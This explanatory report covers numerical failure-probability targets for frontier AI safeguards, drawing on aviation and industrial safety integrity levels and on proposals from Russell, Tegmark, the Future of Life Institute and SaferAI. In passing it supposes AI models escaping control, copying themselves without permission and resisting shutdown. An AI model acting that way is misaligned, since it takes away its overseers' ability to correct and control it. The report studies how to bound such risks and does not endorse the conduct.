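# Numerical failure-probability targets for frontier AI safeguards: the proposals, the evidence problem and the qualitative alternative

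## What is a numerical failure target, and how do aviation and industry use one?

A numerical failure target is a stated maximum for how often a safeguard may fail, usually a power of ten. Aircraft certification and industrial safety engineering have used such targets for decades. Some researchers and campaigners now want them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The targets would apply both to safeguards that stop people misusing the models and to measures that keep the models themselves from behaving harmfully.

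A company whose chatbot knows enough chemistry to help somebody make a nerve agent might use a filter to block such requests. A failure target of one in a thousand would mean that, on average, no more than one in every thousand of these requests gets a useful answer. Safety engineers call each occasion on which a safeguard has to work a *demand*, and the chance that it fails on a demand the *probability of failure on demand* (PFD). The filter's target is therefore a PFD of 0.001. Questions about cooking or homework do not count as demands, because the filter has nothing to stop. The expected harm also depends on the number of dangerous requests. A filter that just meets the target would let through an average of one request per century if it faced ten a year, but ten every year if it faced ten thousand.

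### Aviation: severity sets the ceiling

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, sets out its scheme for airliners in advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced a 1988 version. A manufacturer identifies the ways the aircraft's systems can fail, called "failure conditions", and assigns each one a severity class based on how it would affect the aircraft and the people aboard. The class determines the highest probability allowed for that failure condition.

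| Severity class | Effect | FAA's term for the permitted likelihood | Ceiling per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins; physical distress, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
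| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) |

Each figure is an average, calculated by dividing the number of times the condition is expected to occur over the working lives of all aircraft of the type by the total hours they will fly. Because component failure data are rarely precise, the FAA may accept a result up to twice the ceiling for major conditions and up to three times the ceiling for the two most severe classes. It does not ask manufacturers to prove the figure for minor conditions.

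According to an FAA appendix, the one-in-a-billion figure comes from the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s. Regulators put the chance of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours. They guessed that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of such accidents, which gave one per ten million hours for all systems together. Checking that total against every hazard at once proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally among them, allowing one per billion flight hours for each.

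So the number applies to a single failure condition, not to the whole aircraft, as the safety engineer Koopman (2024) also notes in a mailing-list post, *Difference between software reliability and astrology*. He calls it a legacy number. Fleets have grown, aircraft fly more hours, and more pieces of equipment can fail catastrophically, so he thinks the ceiling could easily be ten to a hundred times too lenient if the aim is never to see such a failure on any aircraft of one type. The arithmetic supports him, since a type that logs 100 million hours, with a hundred conditions all exactly at the ceiling, would have ten catastrophic failures on average. The FAA keeps the number, citing the safety record of airliners in service, which it credits as much to the accompanying design rules as to the number itself.

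Under the FAA's rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable, and a group of failures counts as single unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. A calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA also does without probabilities in some areas where the figures would be meaningless. It considers errors by crews and maintenance staff infeasible to quantify. It exempts certain evacuation equipment because nobody can work out the probability of the many situations that lead to an evacuation. For that equipment, it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

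### Industry: the safety integrity levels

The forum post *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* tabulates the power-of-ten limits that also govern buildings, dams, rocket launches and nuclear plants. The scheme that matters most for the AI debate is IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for safety systems that rely on electronics or software. It first appeared in 1998, and engineers now use the 2010 edition, according to the university text *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026). The standard covers emergency shutdown systems, railway signals and machine guards.

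A requirement under the standard states what a safety system must do and how reliably it must do it. In a guide to the first edition, the IEC (2004) gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 millimetres, the blade must stop within one second. The required reliability is expressed as a *safety integrity level* (SIL) from 1 to 4. A reliability target has no meaning unless the task is specified, which is a problem for any proposal that sets a number for "AI safeguards" in general.

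Each level covers a tenfold range, and the standard gives the ranges in two different units.

| Level | Low demand: probability of failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each level's range includes its lower end but not its upper end. The dividing line between the columns is one demand a year, according to guidance from the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs. An emergency shut-down system may go unused for years, so what matters is whether it works when needed. A railway signalling system protects people all the time, and a dangerous failure is likely to affect a train soon after it occurs, so engineers count failures per hour.

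The choice of column makes a large difference for AI. The nerve-agent filter, with a PFD of 0.001, receives ten thousand dangerous requests a year. That is far more than one demand a year, so the right-hand column applies. The filter fails ten times a year, or roughly once every 900 hours, which is more than a hundred times too often for SIL 1. The left-hand column would wrongly rate it SIL 2. A SIL quoted for an AI safeguard therefore means little without the mode.

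### How engineers choose a level

Suppose that a reactor in a chemical plant overheats dangerously about once in 10 years. If nothing intervenes, it releases toxic gas. The operator and the regulator agree to tolerate such a release once in 10,000 years, and they want an automatic shut-down system to reduce releases to that frequency. The system's required PFD equals the tolerable frequency of the harm divided by the frequency of demands, according to the automation company Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*

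PFD = (1/10,000 per year) ÷ (1/10 per year) = 0.001

The system may fail on one demand in a thousand, so it must make the release a thousand times rarer than it would otherwise be. This figure of 1,000, the inverse of the PFD, is the *risk reduction factor*, although Omron uses that term for the PFD ratio itself. A PFD of exactly 0.001 is at the strict end of SIL 2, and an engineer who wanted any margin would specify SIL 3.

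The required PFD depends on the demand rate and the tolerable frequency. If the reactor overheats once a year instead of once every ten years, the required PFD drops to 0.0001 and the system must meet the next level up. Engineers can estimate the demand rate from knowledge of the plant, but the tolerable frequency is a decision about how much harm people should have to accept, not something engineers can calculate. The calculation also assumes that no other barrier would prevent a release if the shut-down system failed.

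Carmakers reach a level through verbal judgement, without this division. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) describes how engineers apply the car industry's standard, ISO 26262. They grade a hazard in words on three scales: how badly it could injure people, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver could control it. A table converts the three grades into a level from A to D. Only the worst combination gets a D, which corresponds to about one failure in 100 million hours. An airbag that fires without cause is a D, while losing the rear lights on both sides is an A.

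### Software: practices in place of a measured probability

According to Lundteigen, a company claiming a SIL must calculate the PFD and also build in enough spare hardware, prevent design faults, use competent staff, record failures in operation and provide other protection while the system is out of service. The required techniques become more rigorous at each higher level.

This is because a calculation covers only some kinds of failure. Valves and relays wear out at random, and engineers can estimate the rate from records of many similar parts. But a mistake in a specification or program is present in every copy from the start and causes a failure whenever the wrong conditions occur. Lundteigen calls these systematic faults and notes that reliability assessments cannot always include them. The IEC acknowledged in 2004 that programmable systems are usually too complex for anyone to determine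 every way they might fail or test everything they might do.

Aviation handles software in much the same way. Where exhaustive testing is impossible or impractical, the FAA lets manufacturers rely on "development assurance", a planned programme to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more damage. For software, the details are in the standard DO-178C, which has five *design assurance levels*, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. According to *What is DO-178C*, an explainer from the engineering software company Ansys, level A has the most objectives and level E has none, and someone other than the person who did the work must check some of the objectives.

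Lohn matches these levels to hourly failure rates, from one in a billion for A to one in a thousand for D, but concedes that this does the standards a disservice. He quotes DO-178C's statement that the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures". No feasible amount of testing could confirm that a level A flight-control program fails only once in a billion hours. Instead of a measurement, the regulator accepts the developer's evidence that it followed the practices.

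This precedent supports AI targets less than it may seem to. An AI model is software, and all copies of it share the same weaknesses, so it is the kind of system for which both industries rely on practices. But those practices assume that a person decided how the program should respond and that a reviewer can check the code against that decision. Lohn points out that the designer of a trained model never made explicit decisions about how it will behave. AI developers could therefore adopt aviation's number much more easily than the practices that support it.

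### Four figures that people confuse

A *risk threshold* limits harm to society by capping how likely an outcome of a given severity may be with all safeguards in place. At the chemical plant, the threshold is one release in 10,000 years. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) cites a British example, that the chance of a reactor failure that could kill more than 100 people should stay below one in ten million a year. A *failure target* caps how likely a single safeguard is to fail, like the PFD of 0.001 for the shut-down system. A safeguard can meet its target while the risk to society exceeds the threshold, if demands on it are more frequent than assumed.

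A *capability threshold* is a level of ability in a model at which its developer must add safeguards. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) quotes Google DeepMind's 2024 definition of these thresholds as levels "at which models may pose heightened risk without additional mitigation". One such level is the ability to help people without expertise develop known biological threats. A capability threshold does not specify how well the added safeguards have to work.

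A *benchmark score* is the share of a fixed set of test items that a model gets right, and it is easily mistaken for a measure of reliability. Aviation's most lenient ceiling is one failure in a thousand hours, and Lohn calculated that a system classifying ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to meet it. A score of 99% falls far short of that. The score may also not estimate the failure rate in service at all, because test items are seldom a random sample of the inputs a model receives in use. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that for images they almost never can be.

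### The safeguards that AI targets would cover

A *misuse safeguard* is a measure that stops users from getting seriously harmful help from a model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter users' inputs and the model's replies, and ban accounts. A demand on such a safeguard is reasonably easy to picture as a request for dangerous help, but the person asking wants the safeguard to fail and can rephrase and try again. The older schemes were developed around accidents. The FAA requires its analysis to cover lightning and bird strikes, but its definition of outside events excludes sabotage. The IEC stated in 2004 that its standard did not cover precautions against unauthorised people who might interfere with a safety system.

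An *alignment measure* is training or testing meant to ensure that a model does not itself pursue harmful or unauthorised ends, for example by acquiring resources to run extra copies of itself without permission. There is no dangerous request to count as the demand, so failures could be counted per task the model performs, per hour it runs, or per model a company trains. "One in a thousand" would mean something different in each case. A per-task target would allow a model that handles a million tasks a day to go wrong a thousand times daily, while a per-model target would allow one bad model in a thousand.

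A developer who claimed to meet a target for either kind of measure would have to justify the claim. Many safety-critical industries do this with a *safety case*, which McDermid and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. They say Google DeepMind's framework already provides for one at its more dangerous capability levels, to keep the number of incidents below a prescribed level. This seems odd to them at first, because any number above zero looks too high for such severe harms. They suggest reading "incident" as any occasion when a safeguard has to act, so that several others must still fail before anyone is harmed.

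## Who has proposed targets for frontier AI, and what numbers do they name?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants AI companies to prove that the risk of losing control of their systems is no more than one in a hundred million a year. This is a threshold for the overall risk and doesn't set a failure target for any single safeguard. Hardly anyone else has proposed a numerical target for frontier AI. The few researchers who want to grade safeguards have borrowed the idea of safety integrity levels but haven't given figures for frontier AI.

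### Russell's limit on losing control

Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, said in December 2025 that he was "looking for proof" that AI companies could reduce the annual risk of "control loss" to one in a hundred million, which he described as in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). He said the companies instead admit that the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three. He was reacting to a review by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, which had just graded the safety practices of eight AI companies.

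Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told a US Senate forum that developers should have to show regulators that a system is safe before they release it, as nuclear, aviation and drug companies do, but he named no numerical target. He conceded that "safe" was too vague to serve as a requirement and proposed starting with a list of unacceptable behaviours, including copying itself, breaking into other computers and defaming real people. He wanted developers to prove that their systems would not do these things. His 2025 demand is more lenient in one respect, since a probability, however tiny, allows some chance of failure.

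Nobody could apply the limit as it stands, because in the announcement Russell does not define control loss or say whether the limit applies to each company or to all of them combined. If it applies to each, eight companies exactly at the limit would together run a risk of eight in a hundred million a year, or about one in 125,000 over a century. Aviation regulators faced the same problem when they divided the total risk they allowed for an aircraft among a hundred failure conditions.

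Russell told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". He returned to the subject in September 2026 without giving a figure. According to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he called for a "barrier across the track" that a company may cross only after demonstrating that its system has the necessary safety properties.

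### Proposals that leave the number open

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants companies trying to build an all-powerful AI to calculate and state the probability that it will escape human control, but he does not say how low that probability must be. He and three of his students call it the "Compton constant", according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). The name refers to the physicist Arthur Compton, whom Tegmark cites as a precedent. Compton later said that he had approved the Trinity test of 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, after calculating the odds of a runaway fusion reaction, which might have set the atmosphere alight, at slightly less than one in three million. Tegmark's own calculation gave a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI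 would threaten humanity's existence.

Tegmark asks companies to disclose their risk estimates, hoping that a figure agreed by several of them would create the political will for global safety rules. A company could meet this demand by announcing a 90% risk and continuing its work. Compton's one in three million would be an obvious candidate for a limit, but it covered a single event, whereas Russell's limit is annual. A company running exactly at Russell's limit would accumulate the same total risk in about 33 years.

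The Future of Life Institute itself came closer to a numerical rule in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (February 2025). The paper sorts AI systems by how many of three properties they have to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in one property goes into Tier 1 and needs only safety audits. A system strong in two goes into Tier 2, where the developer must submit an assessment "bounding the risk of major harm below authorized levels", and the authorities in every country where people can use the system must approve it.

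The institute calls this a quantitative guarantee, but it names no probability, doesn't define "major harm" and gives no period. The closest it comes to a target is its claim that US nuclear plants must show an annual meltdown risk below one in a million. The omission matters because the institute placed an existing model in Tier 2, o3, which OpenAI had recently released.

Tier 3, for systems strong in all three properties, requires formal verification instead of a probability. The developer must prove mathematically that the system meets its specification and will never resist being turned off. Above Tier 3, the institute would prohibit any system that uses more than a set amount of computing power until an international agreement lifts the cap. Its standards therefore require a failure probability only in the middle of the scale, and national authorities would choose the number.

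Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), then at the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, give the fullest account of what a numerical target would have to specify in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Their sample threshold is that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing X amount of economic damage by more than Y percentage points. They don't set X or Y for any risk, and think regulators have the most legitimate claim to do so.

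Under their proposal, a company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then maps how a model could cause harm and sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed that limit without added safeguards. The company relies mainly on this threshold for day-to-day decisions, because risk estimates are still too unreliable to use alone.

Several choices come before the figure, and each one changes what the figure means:

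- **Which harms count.** A limit that covers fewer kinds of accident should be stricter, since it covers a smaller part of the total risk. US regulators once set three separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch, then replaced them with a single limit of one in 10,000. The permitted total hardly changed.
- **Over what period.** Koessler and colleagues think 12 months might suit AI companies because it matches the business year. They point out that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so a 12-month limit would miss it.
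- **Compared with what.** Cyberattacks happen without AI, so a limit should usually apply to the increase that AI causes. The increase has to be in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. It is unclear whether the starting point should include the AI systems already on sale. If it includes competitors' future systems, each company could excuse its own recklessness by predicting everyone else's.

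Russell's limit settles the period and little else.

Governments have not supplied figures either. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". The wording let them define these thresholds by what a model can do, without estimating risk, and Koessler and colleagues report that companies did so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company's framework at 7% for setting a risk tolerance, having found no explicit statement of one. It recommends that the company state the maximum risk it would accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity.

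### Does the nuclear comparison hold up?

Russell has explained his figure several times, but the nuclear limit behind it varies between reports. In Whitworth's interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he started from a one-in-ten-million annual chance of a meltdown and said that if people accept that, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports him saying that European nuclear plants have to keep their risk of failure below one in ten million a year. The New World's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, a column about a talk he gave in Munich, gives the accepted risk of a meltdown as one in a million.

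None of this matches what most regulators require of a reactor. They set separate limits for core damage, in which the fuel overheats and may melt, and for a large release, in which radioactive material escapes from the plant. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists both limits. The United States and Japan accept a one in 10,000 chance of core damage a year, while Russia, France, Finland, Canada and the international advisory group INSAG accept one in 100,000. The limits for a large release range from one in 100,000 a year in the United States and Japan to one in ten million in Russia and France.

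One in ten million is a real nuclear limit, but it is the strictest on the list and applies to a large release of radioactive material. The same two countries accept a risk a hundred times higher for a meltdown. The Future of Life Institute's figure of one in a million for American plants is also a hundred times stricter than the American criterion for core damage. According to Koessler and colleagues, British nuclear regulation treats a plant's risk of killing a member of the public as "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. That figure applies to deaths rather than meltdowns, and a meltdown may not kill anyone.

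Russell's limit of one in a hundred million is stricter than every nuclear criterion on the list. It is 1,000 to 10,000 times stricter than the criteria for core damage and ten times stricter than the strictest criterion for a large release. The phrase "in line with nuclear reactor requirements" is therefore wrong if it means that regulators require the same of reactors.

Russell's limit makes more sense as an extrapolation from the limit for reactor accidents, which is how he presents it in the interview with Whitworth. Extinction is worse than a reactor accident, so he sets the limit ten to a hundred times lower. Other rules for scaling the limit would give very different numbers.

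One common rule holds the expected number of deaths per year constant, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* explains this relation in its entry on US guidelines for dams. If society accepts a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, an event that kills all eight billion people would have to be eight million times rarer, with a chance of one in eight trillion per year. Russell's limit is 80,000 times higher.

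American nuclear regulators set a goal that a plant should add less than 0.1% to the risks of early death and cancer that people already face. Analysts converted this into absolute frequencies using background risks from the 1980s, and regulators still refer to the results. The New World's column likens an extinction risk of one in 100 million to the risk from an asteroid. If that is the background risk, the 0.1% rule would require AI to add less than one in 100 billion a year.

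These sums do not show that either answer is right. They show how much depends on a choice that the nuclear comparison conceals.

Russell's estimates of how far companies exceed the limit also need care. Whitworth quotes him as saying that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, while The New World gives ten million and Mint "10 to 50 million". The larger multiples come from dividing probabilities such as 10% by the limit of one in 100 million. But that limit is annual, and the company chiefs gave their percentages without a time period. Whitworth reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of catastrophic harm at 25%. Spread evenly over 20 years, that would be about 1.4% a year, or 1.4 million times the limit instead of 25 million. This correction barely weakens his argument, because a risk anywhere near 1% a year would fail every nuclear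 criterion on the list.

### How rare must an accident with 1,000 deaths be?

Borrowing a limit from another industry would not settle the figure, because limits vary between industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of regulators' limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. The accepted frequencies range from one in a million a year to one in a hundred billion a year, a 100,000-fold difference.

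Both ends of the range come from European regulators dealing with hazardous activities. For transporting dangerous substances, British safety regulators treat a risk of one in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one in a million as acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, Switzerland's environment office treats one in a billion as unacceptable and one in a hundred billion as acceptable. The risk British regulators accept is therefore a thousand times higher than the one the Swiss office rejects. Russell's one in a hundred million falls in the middle of the range of acceptable risks, although he means it for an event that could kill everybody.

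Regulators agree much more closely about the risk to one person. Many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. Koessler and colleagues suspect that most regulators copied the figure from each other, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Shipping regulators are an exception. They estimated aviation's benefit per life lost, using airlines' revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need a similar analysis because its benefits may be unmatched in other industries. But they note that the shipping method might fail for AI because a company's revenue may not reflect what a scientific discovery is worth to everyone else.

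*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* looks at existing safety limits, such as European building rules that allow a concert hall about a one in ten million chance of structural failure a year. The author concludes that society sets most limits so low that failures almost never happen, and that many people tolerate chances of extinction far above the limits that protect individual lives. The post proposes no numerical limit for AI. Its author does not want "regulation asking for fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments", and prefers a general duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable.

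The most defensible use of the borrowed numbers is to show that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable in any other regulated industry. They are not a basis for choosing between a limit of one in a million and one in a trillion for AI.

### Grading the safeguards themselves

A limit on catastrophe doesn't give engineers a specification to work to. Safety integrity levels would, and in 2020 Lohn tried applying them to machine learning. He used image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture, because they were then among AI's most celebrated successes. The best ones were right on their first guess nearly 90% of the time, and had the right answer among five guesses well over 90% of the time.

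These are poor results by the standards of safety engineering. Judged per use, the best classifiers would reach only SIL 1 when allowed five guesses, and no level when allowed one. Lohn calculated that, judged per hour, even a classifier allowed five guesses would have to wait more than ten hours between pictures to reach aviation's most lenient level. He concluded that AI's poor reliability was a more immediate problem than the difficulty of testing it.

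Lohn wanted to give designers a rough idea of the standards they would face, and he did not propose a level for any AI product. His failure rates are now out of date, and they came from programs that nobody was trying to trick. He also observed that a safety level applies to a whole function, so engineers can meet it by combining weaker parts. The car industry's standard lets two level B components replace one at the top level, D, provided that they are properly independent. Likewise, a frontier AI company that uses refusal training, filters and account bans could seek a level for the combination if it could show the same independence.

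In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), from the University of York, think that safety cases for AI models depend too much on tests shortly before release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because its makers made sound decisions throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. They suggest that standards equivalent to SILs could help to clarify what frontier AI developers should do and measure.

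Feakins and colleagues see a possible equivalent in the levels that developers have already defined, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. They would like industry standards for the separate hazards that make up these levels, including help with chemical or biological weapons.

The developers' levels only partly resemble SILs, because they are capability thresholds and don't specify how often the safeguards may fail. Suppose two companies have models at the same level, and both install filters against requests for nerve agents. One filter misses one request in ten, and the other misses one in ten thousand. The filters would be far apart on the SIL scale, but the models would still be at the same capability level.

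Feakins and colleagues do not supply the missing figures. They acknowledge that safety engineers have long had reservations about SILs, and they expect many quantitative methods to struggle with frontier AI. They also identify a problem with any limit that multiplies probability by severity. If a model has any chance of causing extinction, however small, the severity appears to be infinite, and so does the risk. To address this, they turn to the British principle that a company must keep reducing risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

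Without agreed standards, developers have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) makes this point by contrasting AI with cars and aircraft, whose standards require more rigour where the risk is higher.

Newer technical work uses probabilities as estimates or units of measurement rather than as targets. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) works through the example of a caregiver robot run by a language model. It assumes a 90% chance that one layer of protection will keep the robot within the conditions it was designed for. As a target, the corresponding 10% failure probability would fall just short of SIL 1. The 90% figure assumes a purpose-built monitor, because frontier models tested without one missed about 12% of requests outside their intended domain, and about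 71% when the testers disguised the requests. The researchers say the calculation is an illustration and does not certify anything.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) is more useful for anyone drafting a target, because it distinguishes quantities that "one in a thousand" could refer to. A developer could measure the probability of failure per task or conversation, the rate of a specified event per response or per hour, or the expected severity of the harm. The choice makes a large difference. If each response independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing dangerous help, a conversation of 50 responses has a nearly one-in-20 chance of containing it at least once.

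None of these works sets a numerical failure-probability target for an individual misuse safeguard or alignment measure for frontier AI, and proposals that do are extremely rare. The non-profit SaferAI has a method for deriving targets from a tolerable level of harm, and Elon Musk's company xAI has adopted numerical criteria for its own models. Targets for alignment measures are even rarer because there is no agreed unit for counting failures.

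| Proposal | What it would limit | Number | Unit or period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lohn, 2020 | Failures of machine-learning systems, with image classifiers as the example | Existing safety levels: 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000 per use, or 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion per hour | Use or hour |
| Koessler and colleagues, 2024 | Harm to society, by likelihood and severity | None | 12 months, as a suggestion |
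| Future of Life Institute, 2025, Tier 2 | "Major harm" | None; national authorities would choose | Not stated |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025, Tier 3 | Failure to meet a specification that includes human control | None; requires a formal proof | Does not apply |
| Tegmark, 2025 | Escape of an all-powerful AI from human control | None; companies would calculate the risk | One probability, with no period |
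| Russell, 2025, in the institute's announcement | Loss of control | 1 in 100 million | Year |
| Russell, 2025, interviewed by Whitworth | Human extinction | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | Year, by analogy with meltdowns |
| Feakins and colleagues, 2026 | Hazards within developers' existing safety levels | None | Not stated |

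## How would a tolerable level of harm become a target for one safeguard?

Russell's limit covers how often people may lose control of an AI. Somebody building a filter needs a different figure, the share of attacks that the filter may let through. To get from one to the other takes the division that engineers use for a chemical plant's shut-down system, with a further step if there is more than one safeguard:

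1. Choose how often the harm may happen.
2. Estimate how often it would happen without the safeguards.
3. Divide the first figure by the second to get the PFD.
4. Share that PFD among the safeguards.

The arithmetic is easy, but the estimate in step 2 and the sharing in step 4 cause most of the trouble.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that ten capable attackers a year try to get a model's help with a biological weapon, and that each has a 1% chance of carrying out a successful attack if nothing hinders them. That makes an average of 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one a decade. Suppose also that society will tolerate only one every 10,000 years.

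PFD = (1/10,000 per year) ÷ (0.1 per year) = 0.001

The safeguards may therefore fail against at most one attacker in a thousand. A demand here is an attacker's whole campaign, however many requests it involves. The calculation assumes that an attacker whose campaign fails does not start another.

With Russell's limit of one in a hundred million a year, the same division gives a PFD of one in ten million, which is stricter than SIL 4's lower bound of one in 100,000. Ten attackers a year is frequent enough for the standard's per-hour column to apply. In that column, Russell's target is still beyond SIL 4, and the milder target drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

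Nobody knows the real number of attackers or their real chance of success, and an error in either passes straight through to the answer.

| Attackers a year | Chance that each would succeed | Successful attacks a year without safeguards | PFD for a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year | PFD for Russell's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 in 10 million |
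| 100 | 1% | 1 | 0.0001 | 1 in 100 million |
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 0.0001 | 1 in 100 million |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 0.00001 | 1 in a billion |

A tenfold error in one input changes the required PFD by a factor of ten, the width of one safety integrity level (SIL). If both inputs are ten times too low, the target should be a hundred times stricter. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 10,000. A developer who believed the top row could almost make do with a safeguard that fails one time in ten, while one who believed the bottom row would need the strict end of SIL 4.

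The limit should apply only to the increase that the AI causes, for the reason Koessler and colleagues gave. If each attacker's chance without AI is 0.2%, 0.02 attacks a year would happen anyway, which is already 200 times the tolerance. The AI then adds 0.08 attacks a year, and the required PFD eases slightly, to 0.00125.

A less obvious assumption is that the safeguards stop skilled attackers as reliably as unskilled ones. An average success rate of 1% might mean that one attacker in a hundred is skilled and certain to succeed, while the other 99 have no chance. Suppose the safeguards fail against one attacker in a thousand, as the target allows, but only skilled attackers get through. There would then be 0.01 successful attacks a year, a hundred times what society tolerates. Someone who can build a weapon is probably also better than average at getting round a filter, so a developer needs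 to know the PFD against the people who could do the damage. That PFD may be far higher than the average over everyone who tries.

### SaferAI: from a tolerance to a mitigation objective

SaferAI has published the most developed method for this kind of derivation in AI. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) start from a "risk tolerance", their term for the limit on harm to society. They prefer to state it as a probability and a severity per year. If nobody can quantify the severity, they would accept a limit on the probability of a described scenario, such as no more than a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the tolerance, and each developer should publish its own until regulators do.

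The developer then turns the tolerance into pairs of thresholds. Each pair consists of a capability level, usually a test score, and a mitigation objective, which is a measurable standard the safeguards must meet once the AI model has that capability. Given a model of how the harm would come about, fixing any two of tolerance, capability and mitigation determines the third.

In the invented example, the tolerance is one attack in 10,000 years and the capability is one that would give an unhindered attacker a 1% chance of success, so the mitigation objective is a PFD of 0.001. If the developer's best achievable safeguards have a PFD of 0.01, it must stop at a weaker model, one that would give the attacker a 0.1% chance. Campos and colleagues expect developers to work in this direction more often, from the safeguards they can build to the capability they can allow, because they have few mitigations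 for the most serious risks. If a developer cannot meet the objective, Campos and colleagues want it to pause development.

They also treat the tolerance as a total that the developer divides among different capabilities, so the target for one safeguard depends on what else the model can do. A developer that reserved half of its one-in-10,000 tolerance for equally severe cyberattacks would have to halve the PFD of its weapons safeguards to 0.0005.

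Campos and colleagues' own illustration, which they label as fictional, pairs a 60% score on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, with "security level 3", a grade of protection against theft of the model. Together these are supposed to keep the chance of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1% a year. Campos and colleagues admit in a footnote that links of this kind remain hard to establish. The illustration also does not produce a PFD.

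For misuse safeguards, they suggest measuring how well the model resists a standard set of *jailbreaks* (tricks for getting past its safeguards) or counting the jailbroken exchanges each month. Converting a monthly count into a PFD also requires the number of attempts. For alignment measures, one suggestion is the percentage of a network's components that researchers can reverse-engineer accurately, but nobody knows how to convert that percentage into a chance of harm. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that by early 2025 nobody had shown a process that could give high assurance about a large language model.

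SaferAI argues that this work is worthwhile because companies already choose a number without admitting it. Its post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes a type of argument that its staff often encountered about Anthropic's third safety level. One person objects that the safeguards at that level still allow a scenario with more than a million deaths. The other puts the chance of this at about 5% and considers that risk acceptable. More testing of the model would not settle their disagreement, because it is about how much risk to accept.

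This is partly right, because any company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk. But a company can accept a risk without having any idea how large it is, so there may be no hidden estimate for SaferAI to reveal.

### Where SaferAI gets its estimates

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out how SaferAI would fill in step 2. They split the risk from a type of attack into four factors:

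- the number of attackers
- the attempts that each makes in a year
- the chance that an attempt succeeds
- the damage that a success does

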